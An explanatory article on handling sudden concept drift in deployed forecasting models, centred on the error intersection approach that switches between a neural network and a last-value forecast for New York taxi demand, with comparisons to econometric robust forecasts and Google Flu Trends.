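# Falling back to simpler models when a deployed predictor meets sudden distribution shift

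## Deployed predictors and sudden change

A deployed predictor is a statistical model that a company or public agency routinely applies to new data to make decisions. The model is fitted to past data, so its accuracy depends on present conditions resembling past ones, and conditions can change within hours. For example, if a snowstorm closes the roads, a model that forecast traffic well on Monday can be badly wrong on Tuesday.

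One remedy is to run a much simpler forecasting rule alongside the main model and use the simpler rule's output while its recent errors are smaller than the main model's. Baier, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) built such a system, the error intersection approach, for taxi demand in New York in *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems*. On an ordinary day the simpler rule is far less accurate than the main model, so the benefit depends on switching at the right moments.

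### One prediction and its error

At three in the afternoon, the taxi system forecasts how many trips yellow cabs will start in one zone of the city before four o'clock. The main model, a small neural network, receives the demand of the last 24 hours, the demand at the same hour and weekday in each of the past four weeks, and the zone, weekday, hour and month. If the model predicts 400 trips and the true count is 380, the error is 20 trips. The system learns the true count at four o'clock, when it also has to make the next forecast.

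*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) divides this cycle into three steps: predict, diagnose (compare the prediction with the true outcome once it arrives) and update the model with the new example. A static model, whose parameters stay fixed between scheduled releases, skips the last step, while an adaptive model updates itself on new data as it runs. For both, the error is the most direct evidence of change, but it is known only after somebody may already have acted on the prediction.

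### What changes, and how fast

Researchers call the change concept drift. A "concept" here is the joint distribution of the inputs $X$ and the outcome $y$, written $p(X,y)$, which gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. Drift has occurred between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ if

$$\exists X: \; p_{t_0}(X,y) \neq p_{t_1}(X,y),$$

or in words, if for at least some inputs the probabilities are no longer what they were. The joint distribution is the product of two parts, $p(X)$ and $p(y \mid X)$. The first describes which inputs turn up, and the second describes which outcomes go with given inputs. Either part can change without the other.

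Virtual drift, or covariate shift, is a change in the inputs alone. In an example from *CaDrift* (2026), all the training images of cars come from sunny days, and winter then brings rain and snow. The weather changes how the images look but not which ones show cars. Real drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Gama and colleagues describe a person who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwellings are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. After the person buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, the same articles keep coming, but those about holiday homes are now relevant and those about dwellings are not.

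Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves "concept drift" for a change in $p(y \mid X)$ with $p(X)$ unchanged. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, acknowledged this narrower usage but chose the broader one because a growing number of publications had done so. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, went further and dropped the distinction between real and virtual drift as inessential in practice. That choice has some merit for a system that monitors its own errors, since a large error is a problem whatever caused it. The distinction matters more when true outcomes are scarce, because a shift in the inputs is visible immediately, while detecting a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes usually requires true outcomes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking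 Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also notes.

In forecasting, one kind of drift can turn into the other. When a storm empties the streets, the taxi network's inputs for the first bad hour look normal and only the outcome is unusual. The network takes the last 24 hours of demand as input, so a few hours later its inputs include these unusual outcomes, in combinations that may hardly occur in its training data.

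Drifts also differ in speed. Drift is sudden when one concept replaces another within one or a few time steps. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) expresses this as a step function, with all data coming from a distribution $P_A$ before $t_0$ and from $P_B$ afterwards. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out and its readings become less accurate. In gradual drift, two concepts alternate for a while, with the new one appearing more and more often. For example, a reader whose interest is moving from flats to holiday homes keeps going back to flats for some time. In recurring drift, an old concept returns. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport use,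 which follows one pattern during the working week and another at the weekend.

These labels depend on the time scale. Žliobaitė points out that the speed and severity of a change are relative to the stretch of data examined, so a storm that builds over six hours is an incremental change in hourly counts and a sudden one in daily counts.

Sources disagree on whether seasonal change counts as drift. Under the definition in *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), hotter weather every summer is part of the concept, not drift. Žliobaitė also excludes strictly periodic seasons, but counts a season whose start is uncertain, such as the summer peak in ice cream sales. Baier and colleagues list summer ice cream sales as recurring drift. Much of the disagreement goes away once the model's inputs are specified. The taxi network receives the weekday, hour and month, so an ordinary Saturday night is not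 drift for it. Without those inputs, the same network could encounter drift twice a week.

Gama and colleagues do not count outliers as drift, because a one-off deviation calls for no adaptation. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) mentions a proposal to write this into the definition by requiring the new concept to last for at least two time points. But an outlier and the first hour of a real change can look exactly alike when they arrive, and a system that reacts to a one-hour jump by copying the latest value will copy the jump just as it ends. A snowstorm lasts long enough to count as drift, and it brings two sudden drifts, one when it begins and one when it ends.

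### Hidden context

The relation between inputs and outcome often changes because of something that is not among the inputs. Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* calls this hidden context. Its example is the phrase "mild weather", which means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. The paper also describes a program that learned to shift work from overloaded computers in a cluster to underloaded ones, using only the lengths of processor and disk queues as inputs. Whether a computer with given queue lengths was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, which the program had no record of. When the mix of work changed, the right decision for the same queue lengths changed too.

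A hidden cause may be a confounder, which influences both the inputs and the outcome. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists drift in a confounder among the forms of drift that alter $p(y \mid X)$.

For New York taxis, the hidden context includes festivals, competitors such as Uber, and weather like the blizzard of January 2015. Baier and colleagues deliberately left all of these out of their model, though they concede that weather data or a calendar of events would probably improve the forecasts considerably. They argue that causes are easy to name in hindsight but would have to be available to a model in real time, and that a model with weather inputs could overfit to weather and miss causes nobody has identified. This is a reasonable argument, but leaving out these inputs accounts for some of the sudden drift in their test, and a taxi company with a good weather feed might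 face less of it.

### The forecast, the two error measures and the delay

The crude rule in the taxi system is the last-value forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest observed one, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t$. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico list it as the naïve method. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, calls it the random walk model and places it at one extreme of a spectrum, with the average of the whole history at the other. The rule has no learned parameters that could go out of date.

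A zone had 410 trips in the last hour, so the forecast for the next hour is 410. If that hour has only 120 trips, the error is 290, and the forecast for the hour after that is 120.

To compare models over a long period, Baier and colleagues use the root mean squared error, or RMSE. One squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

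The result is in the same units as the forecast (trips, here), and the squaring gives large errors extra weight.

Errors of 10, 10, 10 and 10 have the same mean as errors of 0, 0, 0 and 40, which is 10, but the RMSE is 10 for the first set and 20 for the second.

An RMSE over several years is no use for deciding what to do in the next hour. For that a switching system needs a measure of recent error, and a common choice is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It comes from industrial quality control, where Roberts introduced it in 1959 under the name of geometric moving average, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. Each new error $e_t$ enters the average with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the old average keeps the remainder:

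$$s_t = \lambda e_t + (1-\lambda)s_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an average that has settled at 10, a new error of 50 moves the average to 30. Two more errors of 50 move it to 40 and then 45.

After $k$ new errors, the old level has a share of $(1-\lambda)^k$ in the average. That share falls to one half after $\ln 2 / \ln(1/(1-\lambda))$ steps, which is one step for $\lambda = 0.5$ and about three for $\lambda = 0.2$. A plain average over the last $W$ errors drops the old level completely after $W$ steps. Choosing $\lambda$ or $W$ involves a trade-off that Gama and colleagues describe for forgetting in general. A system that discards old data faster reacts sooner but is also more sensitive to noise.

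None of these errors can be calculated until the true outcome arrives. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome, which is called the "label" in machine learning. For the taxis, this delay is one hour.

The error of the 15:00 forecast is known at 16:00, in time for the next forecast. If counts arrived 24 hours late, the system would issue 24 forecasts before it had the error of the first.

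A long delay also harms the last-value forecast directly, because the latest observed value is then out of date. In some applications the true value never becomes available. Gama and colleagues mention an industrial boiler whose operators want to know the fuel flow but can only estimate it afterwards from the records.

Even with a short delay, recent errors are useful only if the near future resembles the recent past. Žliobaitė observes that the designers of most methods for handling drift assume this but rarely say so.

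### Four ways to respond

Baier and colleagues classify responses to drift by whether the system detects drift explicitly and whether the model itself changes.

| | The model stays as it is | The model changes |
|---|---|---|
| **No explicit detection** | One static model for all conditions | Continual updating, for instance on a sliding window of recent data |
| **Explicit detection** | A switch to another existing model | Retraining or replacement after an alarm |

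A single static model takes the least computing power, but its users have to put up with its errors during a sudden drift. Continual updating does better in principle, but the window size is hard to choose. A short window follows changes quickly but makes the model worse in stable periods, and a long one does the reverse. Updating also takes computing power, and Baier and colleagues note that on a small device the retraining may not finish before the next prediction is due.

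Retraining only after an alarm avoids constant retraining. The Drift Detection Method, which Lu and colleagues describe as one of the most-cited algorithms of this kind, tracks a model's error rate against two thresholds. At the lower threshold it starts building a new model while the old one continues to predict, and at the higher one the new model takes over. After a sudden change, however, there is very little data from the new concept for training the new model. Widmer and Kubat similarly point out that a narrow window will not hold enough examples for a stable description of the concept.

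The fallback strategy belongs in the lower left cell because both models exist before the drift begins and neither learns from it. The system only changes which model supplies the prediction. "Static" still allows for maintenance in the taxi system, where Baier and colleagues retrain the neural network once a year to follow the slow trend in demand and use the switch only for sudden drift.

It is debatable whether the strategy belongs in the "explicit detection" row. Žliobaitė's older classification separates methods that wait for a trigger, usually a change detector, from methods that keep several models and choose among them by estimated performance. The error intersection approach chooses by recent performance before every prediction, which would put it in the second group, but Baier and colleagues treat the crossing of the two error curves as the detection of a drift. If a change in demand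 harms both models but leaves the main one ahead, a good drift detector should raise an alarm because the stream has changed, while an error comparison should keep the main model in use because it is still doing better.

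## Why a simple forecast can win after a sudden change

Switching to the last-value forecast makes sense only if it becomes more accurate than the main model at some point after a change. That depends mostly on how large the change is compared with the ordinary noise in the outcome, and simple algebra gives the size at which the two forecasts are equally accurate.

### A jump in the level

Suppose the outcome is a constant level $\mu$ plus noise,

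$$y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise terms are independent of each other and have mean zero and variance $s^2$. Let the main model be as good as a model can be in normal times, so that it predicts exactly $\mu$. Its only error is the noise, and its mean squared error is $s^2$. The error of the last-value forecast is $y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$. This contains two independent noise terms, so the mean squared error is $2s^2$ and the RMSE is 41% higher than the main model's.

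Now let the level jump by $d$ while the main model keeps predicting $\mu$. Its error becomes $d + \varepsilon_t$, with mean squared error $d^2 + s^2$. The last-value forecast misses the jump too, because the latest observation still comes from the old level. Its mean squared error in that first period is $d^2 + 2s^2$, slightly worse than the main model's. From the second period on, both the outcome and the copied value come from the new level, $d$ cancels, and the mean squared error is back to $2s^2$. The last-value forecast is then the better one if

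$$2s^2 < d^2 + s^2, \quad \text{that is, if } |d| > s.$$

For example, a taxi zone might have a level of 400 trips an hour and noise with a standard deviation of 20. If a storm cuts the level to 250, then $d = -150$.

| RMSE, in trips | Main model | Last-value forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| First hour of the storm | 151.3 | 152.6 |
| Each later hour of the storm | 151.3 | 28.3 |

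A drop of only 20 trips would have made the two forecasts equal from the second hour on. *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Castle, 2021) makes the same argument for an outcome produced by a process of any complexity, provided the outcome's mean is constant before the shift.

### Daily patterns, delays and short disturbances

Taxi demand rises and falls over the day, and a good main model has learned the pattern. If demand normally changes by $c$ trips from one hour to the next, the last-value forecast misses that change, and its mean squared error rises to $c^2 + 2s^2$. After a jump, it beats the main model only if $d^2 > c^2 + s^2$. In the example, a normal climb of 60 trips raises the last-value forecast's RMSE to 66, still far below the main model's 151. A normal climb of 150 trips, as might happen in the morning rush, raises it to 153, so the main model is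 slightly better even though its level is wrong by 150 trips.

This assumes that the storm removes the same number of trips from every hour. A blizzard that stops nearly all traffic also flattens the daily pattern. Baier and colleagues found almost no taxi demand during the night and early morning of 27 January 2015, when travel bans were in force. When demand is zero, a forecast that repeats the last observed value is correct until trips resume.

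The last-value forecast misses a second time when the disturbance ends. Let the shift last $m$ hours, and let the latest known outcome always be $h$ hours older than the outcome to be forecast ($h = 1$ for the taxis). If $m$ is at least $h$, the last-value forecast is off by $d$ in the first $h$ hours of the shift and again in the first $h$ hours after it. The expected squared errors over this whole stretch, leaving out the daily pattern, add up to

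$$\underbrace{m d^2 + (m+h)s^2}_{\text{main model}} \quad \text{and} \quad \underbrace{2h d^2 + 2(m+h)s^2}_{\text{last-value forecast}},$$

so the last-value forecast has the lower total only if $(m-2h)d^2 > (m+h)s^2$. However large the shift is, it has to last more than twice as long as the lag. With hourly counts that arrive promptly, a spike of one or two hours always favours the main model. A three-hour shift favours the last-value forecast if it is larger than $2s$, and a six-hour shift if it is larger than about $1.3s$.

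If the latest available count were 24 hours older than the hour to be forecast, a storm would have to last more than two days for the simple forecast to win. This is true whether the lag comes from slow reporting or from forecasting a day ahead. A lag of exactly 24 hours helps slightly because the copied count comes from the same hour of the day, so most of the daily pattern cancels.

A switching system can do better than these totals by using the main model for most of the time before and after the storm. But the first large error does not show whether the disturbance will last. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) point out in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a forecaster should follow the latest value after a real shift but ignore it after a measurement error.

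### Main models that use recent values

The main model in the derivation receives no recent outcomes, whereas the taxi network receives the last 24 hours of demand. The simplest model of this kind is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the latest value and $1-w$ on the old level. From the second hour after a jump its mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + (1+w^2)s^2,$$

and the last-value forecast beats it only if $d^2 > \frac{1+w}{1-w}s^2$. With $w = 0.5$, the RMSE in the storm is 78 trips instead of 151, and the break-even shift rises from 20 trips to 35. With $w = 0.9$ it is 87 trips. The more a model relies on recent values, the larger the shift has to be before the last-value forecast is worth using.

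A neural network does not necessarily behave like a weighted average. After an unfamiliar run of low counts, its forecasts may be much too high or much too low, and we cannot work out the size of that error algebraically. Only a test on real data can show how much the last-value forecast improves on such a network.

Noise is also rarely independent from one hour to the next. If successive deviations from the level have a correlation of $\rho$, the last-value forecast has a mean squared error of $2(1-\rho)s^2$ in a stable period. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, this forecast beats a main model that ignores recent outcomes, even without a change. The derivation therefore understates how well the last-value forecast does against a model without recent inputs and overstates how well it does against one that has them.

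### Robust forecasting devices in economics

Economists have the same problem when a recession or a new law changes the average of the series they forecast. Castle, Clements and Hendry call this a location shift and argue that location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, which they define as forecasts turning out significantly worse than the forecaster had reason to expect.

If a model omits a relevant variable but the world stays the same, its forecasts are less precise, but they are right on average and about as accurate as its past fit would suggest. If the coefficients change but the mean of the outcome doesn't change, the errors get larger but still average out to zero. If the mean changes, every forecast is off in the same direction until someone updates the model, even if the model was exactly correct before the shift.

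Many economic models are built to return to an average. In a single-variable version, the change in a series $x$ is

$$\Delta x_t = \alpha(x_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the equilibrium and $\alpha$ is negative. With $\alpha = -0.1$, the forecast closes a tenth of the gap to $\mu$ in each period. This is the weighted average from above with $w = 0.9$. If the equilibrium moves to $\mu^*$, the data head for $\mu^*$ while the forecasts keep pulling back towards $\mu$. The average error is $-\alpha(\mu^*-\mu)$ in every period, and new data do not reduce it. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, counts almost all regression equations and most other econometric systems as members of this class.

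The remedy is to remove the fixed average from the forecast. One robust device predicts that the next growth rate will equal the latest one, just as the last-value forecast predicts that the next level will equal the latest level. Like every method, it misses the shift when it happens, but its errors soon average near zero again. Hendry explains that such a crude method can work so well because the latest observation already includes the effect of every cause, measured or not, and of every change in the economy, so the forecaster does not have to estimate any of them.

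The price is a larger error variance. The unpredictable shocks count twice, as in the derivation, and every cause enters one period late. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the shocks, Hendry gives approximate mean squared errors of

$$\alpha^2(\mu^*-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 2\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2+\alpha}\right)$$

for the equilibrium model and the differenced device. With $\alpha = -0.1$, a shift of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.015$, the first is about six times the second.

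Those values come from a real case. In 1984 a British law allowed banks to pay interest on chequing accounts, which made holding money in them more attractive. A model that still used the old interest rate as the cost of holding money predicted a large fall in the demand for money, but demand was in its largest sustained rise on record. Hendry compared several forecasts of quarterly growth in real money over the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989.

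| Forecast | Mean error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Old model, differenced | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Model with the correct interest rate | 0.06% | 1.14% |
| Correct model, differenced | 0.05% | 1.79% |
| Latest growth rate repeated | below 0.001% | 2.25% |

Differencing cut the RMSE of the wrong model by almost two thirds but raised that of the correct model by more than half. Castle and colleagues compare such devices to insurance, because they add some error when nothing has shifted and reduce it after a shift. Hendry's example favours the method, though, because he chose an episode with a known, large and permanent shift. The fitted models also used interest rates and inflation from the same quarter as the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

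Forecasting with an average of several recent values can reduce the error. When Hendry replaced the latest quarterly growth rate with the average over the latest year, the RMSE fell from 2.25% to 1.8%. But an average adjusts more slowly to a change. In the taxi example, the mean of the last four counts takes four hours to adjust, after which its RMSE is 22.4 trips, against 28.3 for the last value. Its smaller later errors make up for its larger early ones only after about 66 hours, or 11 hours if the jump is $3s$ instead of $7.5s$. Exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that weights past outcomes as an EWMA does, has the same trade-off. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023) say in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* that it adapts to shifts reasonably well, and that machine-learning forecasters normally have no such mechanism built in.

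### Correcting the main model instead of replacing it

Castle and colleagues show that differencing a fitted model amounts to adding the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the taxi example, the main model's latest error is about −150 trips, and adding it to the next forecast corrects the level while keeping the daily pattern. Even in the rush hour, the corrected forecast has an RMSE of 28.3 trips, while the last-value forecast and the uncorrected model are both off by more than 150.

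The correction works badly if the storm removes a share of the trips instead of a fixed number. Suppose demand falls to a tenth of normal. An hour that normally has 400 trips then has only 40, so the error is −360. If the next hour normally has 250 trips, the corrected forecast is 250 − 360 = −110. The true count is 25, so the last-value forecast of 40 is much closer.

Castle and colleagues tested both approaches on British data from the last great recession, forecasting annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. Adding the latest error to the forecasts of a model based only on past growth reduced their RMSE from 1.65 to 0.98 percentage points. Differencing a model that also included inflation and interest rates reduced its RMSE from 2.04 to 1.14. Simply repeating the last value gave an RMSE of 1.61, barely better than the first model without correction,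 probably because annual growth fell over several quarters and a forecast that repeats the latest value lags behind a continuing fall.

Unemployment showed no such shift over 2009–2014, and the correction made one model's forecasts less accurate, raising its RMSE from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. The last-value forecast fell in between, at 1.00. Six annual forecasts are too few to rank methods reliably, but the pattern agrees with the theory. For 1944–1949, when unemployment did shift, the last-value forecast was one of the two best methods.

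### The test against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits related to flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, but with a delay of about a week. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on 2007–2008, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

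The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google expanded it to about 160 variables, and the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) cites news reports from February 2013 that the model's estimate was more than double the official share. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

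Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared this service with a last-value forecast, which they call the recency heuristic. The CDC releases each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, and the heuristic uses that figure as the forecast for the week of the release. The comparison ran from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015, the whole period for which Google's estimates exist, and used whichever version of Google's model was active at the time.

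The mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign, was 0.20 percentage points for the last-value forecast and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The last-value forecast was also closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions. A linear regression on the latest figure, refitted every week, did about as well as the last-value forecast. Copying the figure from the same time a year earlier did much worse, with an error of 0.73, because one flu year can be very different from the next.

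The main comparison may be flawed because it used the CDC's final, revised figures, which nobody had on the Friday in question. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated it with the initial reports. The errors were 0.27 for the last-value forecast, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. The last-value forecast was still more accurate than Google, by a smaller margin, but less accurate than the regression. Initial reports were missing for some weeks, mostly in summer, so the two comparisons do not cover quite the same period.

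These averages cover eight years, so they provide little evidence about sudden change in particular. The clearest example of sudden change is the swine flu outbreak. Google's model had learned that flu is a winter disease, and its estimates were too low in the summer of 2009, while the last-value forecast followed the outbreak with a week's delay. But that episode does not explain the overall gap, because in the period after Google's first update, its model's error was 0.38 and the last-value forecast's was 0.19. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that media reports also led healthy people to search for flu, and they note that Google's first two versions became less accurate over time. Both are failures of one particular model, so a better-maintained one could have been harder to beat.

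In one of four commentaries the journal published, Castle agreed that complex models should be tested against simple ones but thought the article had confused simplicity with adaptability. The derivation supports her. A model that always predicts $\mu$ is about as simple as a model can be, but it fails after the jump because its prediction never changes. She added that the last-value forecast cannot keep up with an exponentially growing epidemic, ignores weekend effects in daily data, and is of no use for comparing policies.

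Castle also rejected overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training data, as a general explanation. She argued that strict selection of variables can prevent it. The main model in the derivation has not overfitted, since it predicts the old level perfectly, but it still forecasts less accurately than the simple model after the change.

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, objected that the evidence came from a single time series, although the article also reported regional results. They also wanted a comparison with standard epidemic models or other machine-learning methods. A modern model trained on many regions might use the course of an outbreak in one region to forecast its course in another. The article also gave only point forecasts, with no indication of their uncertainty, which matters to a hospital planning for a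 bad week.

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues answered that selecting 45 search terms out of 50 million had not saved Google's model, and that Castle had offered no evidence that stricter selection would have. They accepted that other comparisons were needed. They also tested forecasts that continue part of the latest trend,

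$$\hat{y}_t = y_{t-1} + a(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}),$$

where $a = 0$ gives the last-value forecast. For values of $a$ from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error on the final figures ranged only from 0.172 to 0.198, so adding a trend helped a little at best.

A trend term makes forecasts worse after a sudden jump. In the second hour of the taxi storm, a forecast with $a = 1$ continues the drop from 400 to 250 and predicts about 100 trips, which is 150 too few. Even after the level has settled, this forecast's mean squared error is $6s^2$, three times that of the last-value forecast.

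## How the error-comparison rule works

Every hour, the error intersection approach chooses between the main model, which Baier and colleagues call the complex model, and the last-value forecast, which they call the simple model. When the two models' recent errors are plotted over time, the system switches models where the curves intersect, which gives the approach its name.

### Several models running side by side

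The rule comes from Hofmann's (2019) master's thesis, *Developing a Streaming-based Architecture for Demand Prediction of Taxi Trips*. He compared several models of New York taxi demand and found that a simple baseline was significantly more accurate than the sophisticated models during certain short periods. He then developed a way to combine models of different complexity to make forecasts more robust, which he called the error intersection approach. The paper with Baier followed in 2020.

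Part of the answer came from software engineering, where Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman had proposed a "rendezvous architecture" for organisations that run dozens or hundreds of models at once. DBTA's *Better Machine Learning Model Management*, an excerpt from their 2017 book, explains the design. All models read the same stream of requests and write their results to a common stream. A program called the rendezvous server collects the results for each request in a separate mailbox and sends one back. It chooses based on how much time has passed, each model's priority and possibly a random number. Operators can run a new model and ignore its output until they know it is stable under real load.

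Simple models have two uses in this architecture. They can serve as a backstop, whose answer the server can send if the preferred model is late or fails, or as a "canary model". Hofmann writes that Dunning and Friedman wanted the canary to reveal shifts in the input data and to give the other models a benchmark. *The Rendezvous Architecture for Machine Learning*, the third chapter of their O'Reilly book, also lists a reference model among the ways to compare models in production.

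The rendezvous server does not choose by accuracy because it normally has to answer long before anyone knows the true outcome. Dunning and Friedman also leave accuracy out of their monitoring. In a later chapter, O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Meta Analytics*, they assume that the models worked properly at the start and check only whether their behavior has changed. The error intersection approach instead uses the simple model as both a benchmark and a substitute, and decides when to switch to it based on recent accuracy. Baier and colleagues also credit paired learners, an earlier classification method that compares a stable model with a reactive one to decide when to retrain the stable one.

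As in the rendezvous architecture, both models make a forecast every hour, even though only one is in use. The system needs current errors for the idle model to determine when to switch back to it. Running both models takes little extra computation because the simple model only copies a number.

The comparison is fair only if demand would have been the same whichever forecast the company had used. That was true in the taxi test, which ran on historical data, but it might not be true in operation. Baier's doctoral dissertation, *Concept Drift Handling in Information Systems* (2021), approximates demand by the number of actual pick-ups. If a company sent more cabs to a zone because the forecast was high, more trips might start there, and the model in use would look better than it was.

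### The two models

The simple model is the last-value forecast, applied to each zone separately. This forecast depends entirely on successive counts being similar, so Baier expects the approach to work better on series with a stronger correlation between recent values.

The complex model is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

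| Input | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Taxi zone | 20 |
| Weekday | 7 |
| Demand in each of the last 24 hours | 24 |
| Demand at the same hour and weekday in the past four weeks | 4 |
| Hour of the day | 2 |
| Month | 2 |

The zone and the weekday are "one-hot" inputs, meaning a row of zeros with a single one in the position of the current zone or day. The hour $h$ enters as a point on a circle,

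$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi h}{24},\; \sin\frac{2\pi h}{24}\right),$$

so that 23:00 and midnight are neighbours. As a plain number, 23 would be as far from 0 as possible. The month enters in the same way, with 12 in place of 24.

The table assumes that the demand history covers only the zone being forecast. Baier and colleagues mention a demand history "over all taxi zones", which could also mean that every forecast uses the history of all 20. Baier's dissertation supports the narrower reading, because it contrasts the same network with another type that receives the demand of every zone at once and can therefore learn how neighbouring zones affect each other. If the narrower reading is right and the network has a single output, it has 59 inputs and 7,809 learned parameters, so it is complex only compared with the last-value forecast.

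Training uses 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on a few of them. Baier and colleagues do not report the loss function, the optimiser or the length of training, so nobody could rebuild the exact network from the paper.

Because the network uses four weekly inputs, the near-zero counts from the blizzard of Tuesday, 27 January 2015 were among its inputs on each of the next four Tuesdays. A storm stops affecting the simple model's predictions after one hour of normal demand, but the network may still be making unusual errors weeks later.

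### The hourly cycle

At 16:00 the counts for the hour since 15:00 arrive. The system calculates how far off each model's 15:00 forecast was, updates the two averages, produces both forecasts for the next hour and issues the one from the model with the lower average. In pseudocode:

```
lam = 2/7                         # assumed value
avg_c, avg_s = first pair of errors    # assumed start

every hour, when the counts y[t] for all zones arrive:

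    err_c = RMSE over the zones of (y[t] - forecast_c[t])
    err_s = RMSE over the zones of (y[t] - forecast_s[t])

    avg_c = lam * err_c + (1 - lam) * avg_c
    avg_s = lam * err_s + (1 - lam) * avg_s

    forecast_c[t+1] = network(inputs known at t)
    forecast_s[t+1] = y[t]

    if avg_s < avg_c:
        issue forecast_s[t+1]
    else:
        issue forecast_c[t+1]     # includes ties (assumed)
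```

The rule takes no account of which model is currently in use. Both averages have the same weights, so the gap between them is itself an EWMA of the hourly differences between the two errors:

$$D_t = \lambda\,(e^{c}_t - e^{s}_t) + (1-\lambda)\,D_{t-1}.$$

The system uses the simple model whenever $D_t$ is positive.

Several lines of the pseudocode are guesses. Baier and colleagues say that the averages cover the errors of the last six hours but do not give the smoothing factor $\lambda$. The dissertation reprints the paper as a chapter, but Baier gives no value there or in the appendix. A common convention sets $\lambda = 2/(N+1)$ for a window of $N$ periods, which is 2/7 for six hours. However, an ordinary EWMA with this factor gives 13% of its weight to errors more than six hours old. If "the last six hours" is meant literally, the system would have to drop those errors and rescale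 the remaining weights.

The paper is also unclear about which error enters the average. In the dissertation, a figure axis is labeled "6-hour EWMA of RMSE", which suggests that the system first combines the errors of all zones in each hour into one RMSE and then averages over the hours. Baier and colleagues also do not explain what happens in the first hours of operation or when the two averages are equal.

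The paper reports 56,951 hourly choices and more than 1.13 million forecasts, or 20 forecasts per choice, so the system seems to make a single choice for all 20 zones. Suppose a local event, such as a festival, throws the complex model off by 400 trips in one zone, while it is off by 50 in each of the other 19 and the simple model is off by 110 everywhere. The RMSE over all zones is 102 for the complex model and 110 for the simple one, so the system keeps the complex model even in the zone where it does badly. A separate choice for each zone would fix this, but it would depend on much noisier errors.

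### A worked example

This example uses invented errors and an assumed smoothing factor of 2/7. In normal conditions, the complex model's error is 50 trips and the simple model's is 110, roughly in line with their long-run errors in the taxi test. A sudden shift lasts from hour 1 to hour 8 and raises the complex model's error to 400 throughout. The simple model's error is 450 in hour 1, when it copies a count from before the shift, and 110 for the rest of the shift. Conditions return to normal in hour 9. The complex model's error immediately returns to 50, while the simple model's error is 450 for that hour and 110 afterward.

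| Hour | Model in use | Complex error | Simple error | Complex average after the hour | Simple average after the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | complex | 50 | 110 | 50 | 110 |
| 1 | complex | 400 | 450 | 150 | 207 |
| 2 | complex | 400 | 110 | 221 | 179 |
| 3 | simple | 400 | 110 | 272 | 160 |
| 4 | simple | 400 | 110 | 309 | 145 |
| 5 | simple | 400 | 110 | 335 | 135 |
| 6 | simple | 400 | 110 | 354 | 128 |
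| 7 | simple | 400 | 110 | 367 | 123 |
| 8 | simple | 400 | 110 | 376 | 119 |
| 9 | simple | 50 | 450 | 283 | 214 |
| 10 | simple | 50 | 110 | 216 | 184 |
| 11 | simple | 50 | 110 | 169 | 163 |
| 12 | simple | 50 | 110 | 135 | 148 |
| 13 | complex | 50 | 110 | 111 | 137 |

The system switches to the simple model after hour 2 and back to the complex model after hour 12. Over hours 1 to 12, its errors total 2,240 trips, compared with 3,400 for the complex model alone. Someone who knew in advance when the shift would start and end could have reduced the total to 1,370. The simple model alone would have totaled 2,000, which is 240 less than the switching system. But in every normal hour its error is 60 trips larger than the complex model's, so that advantage would have disappeared by hour 16.

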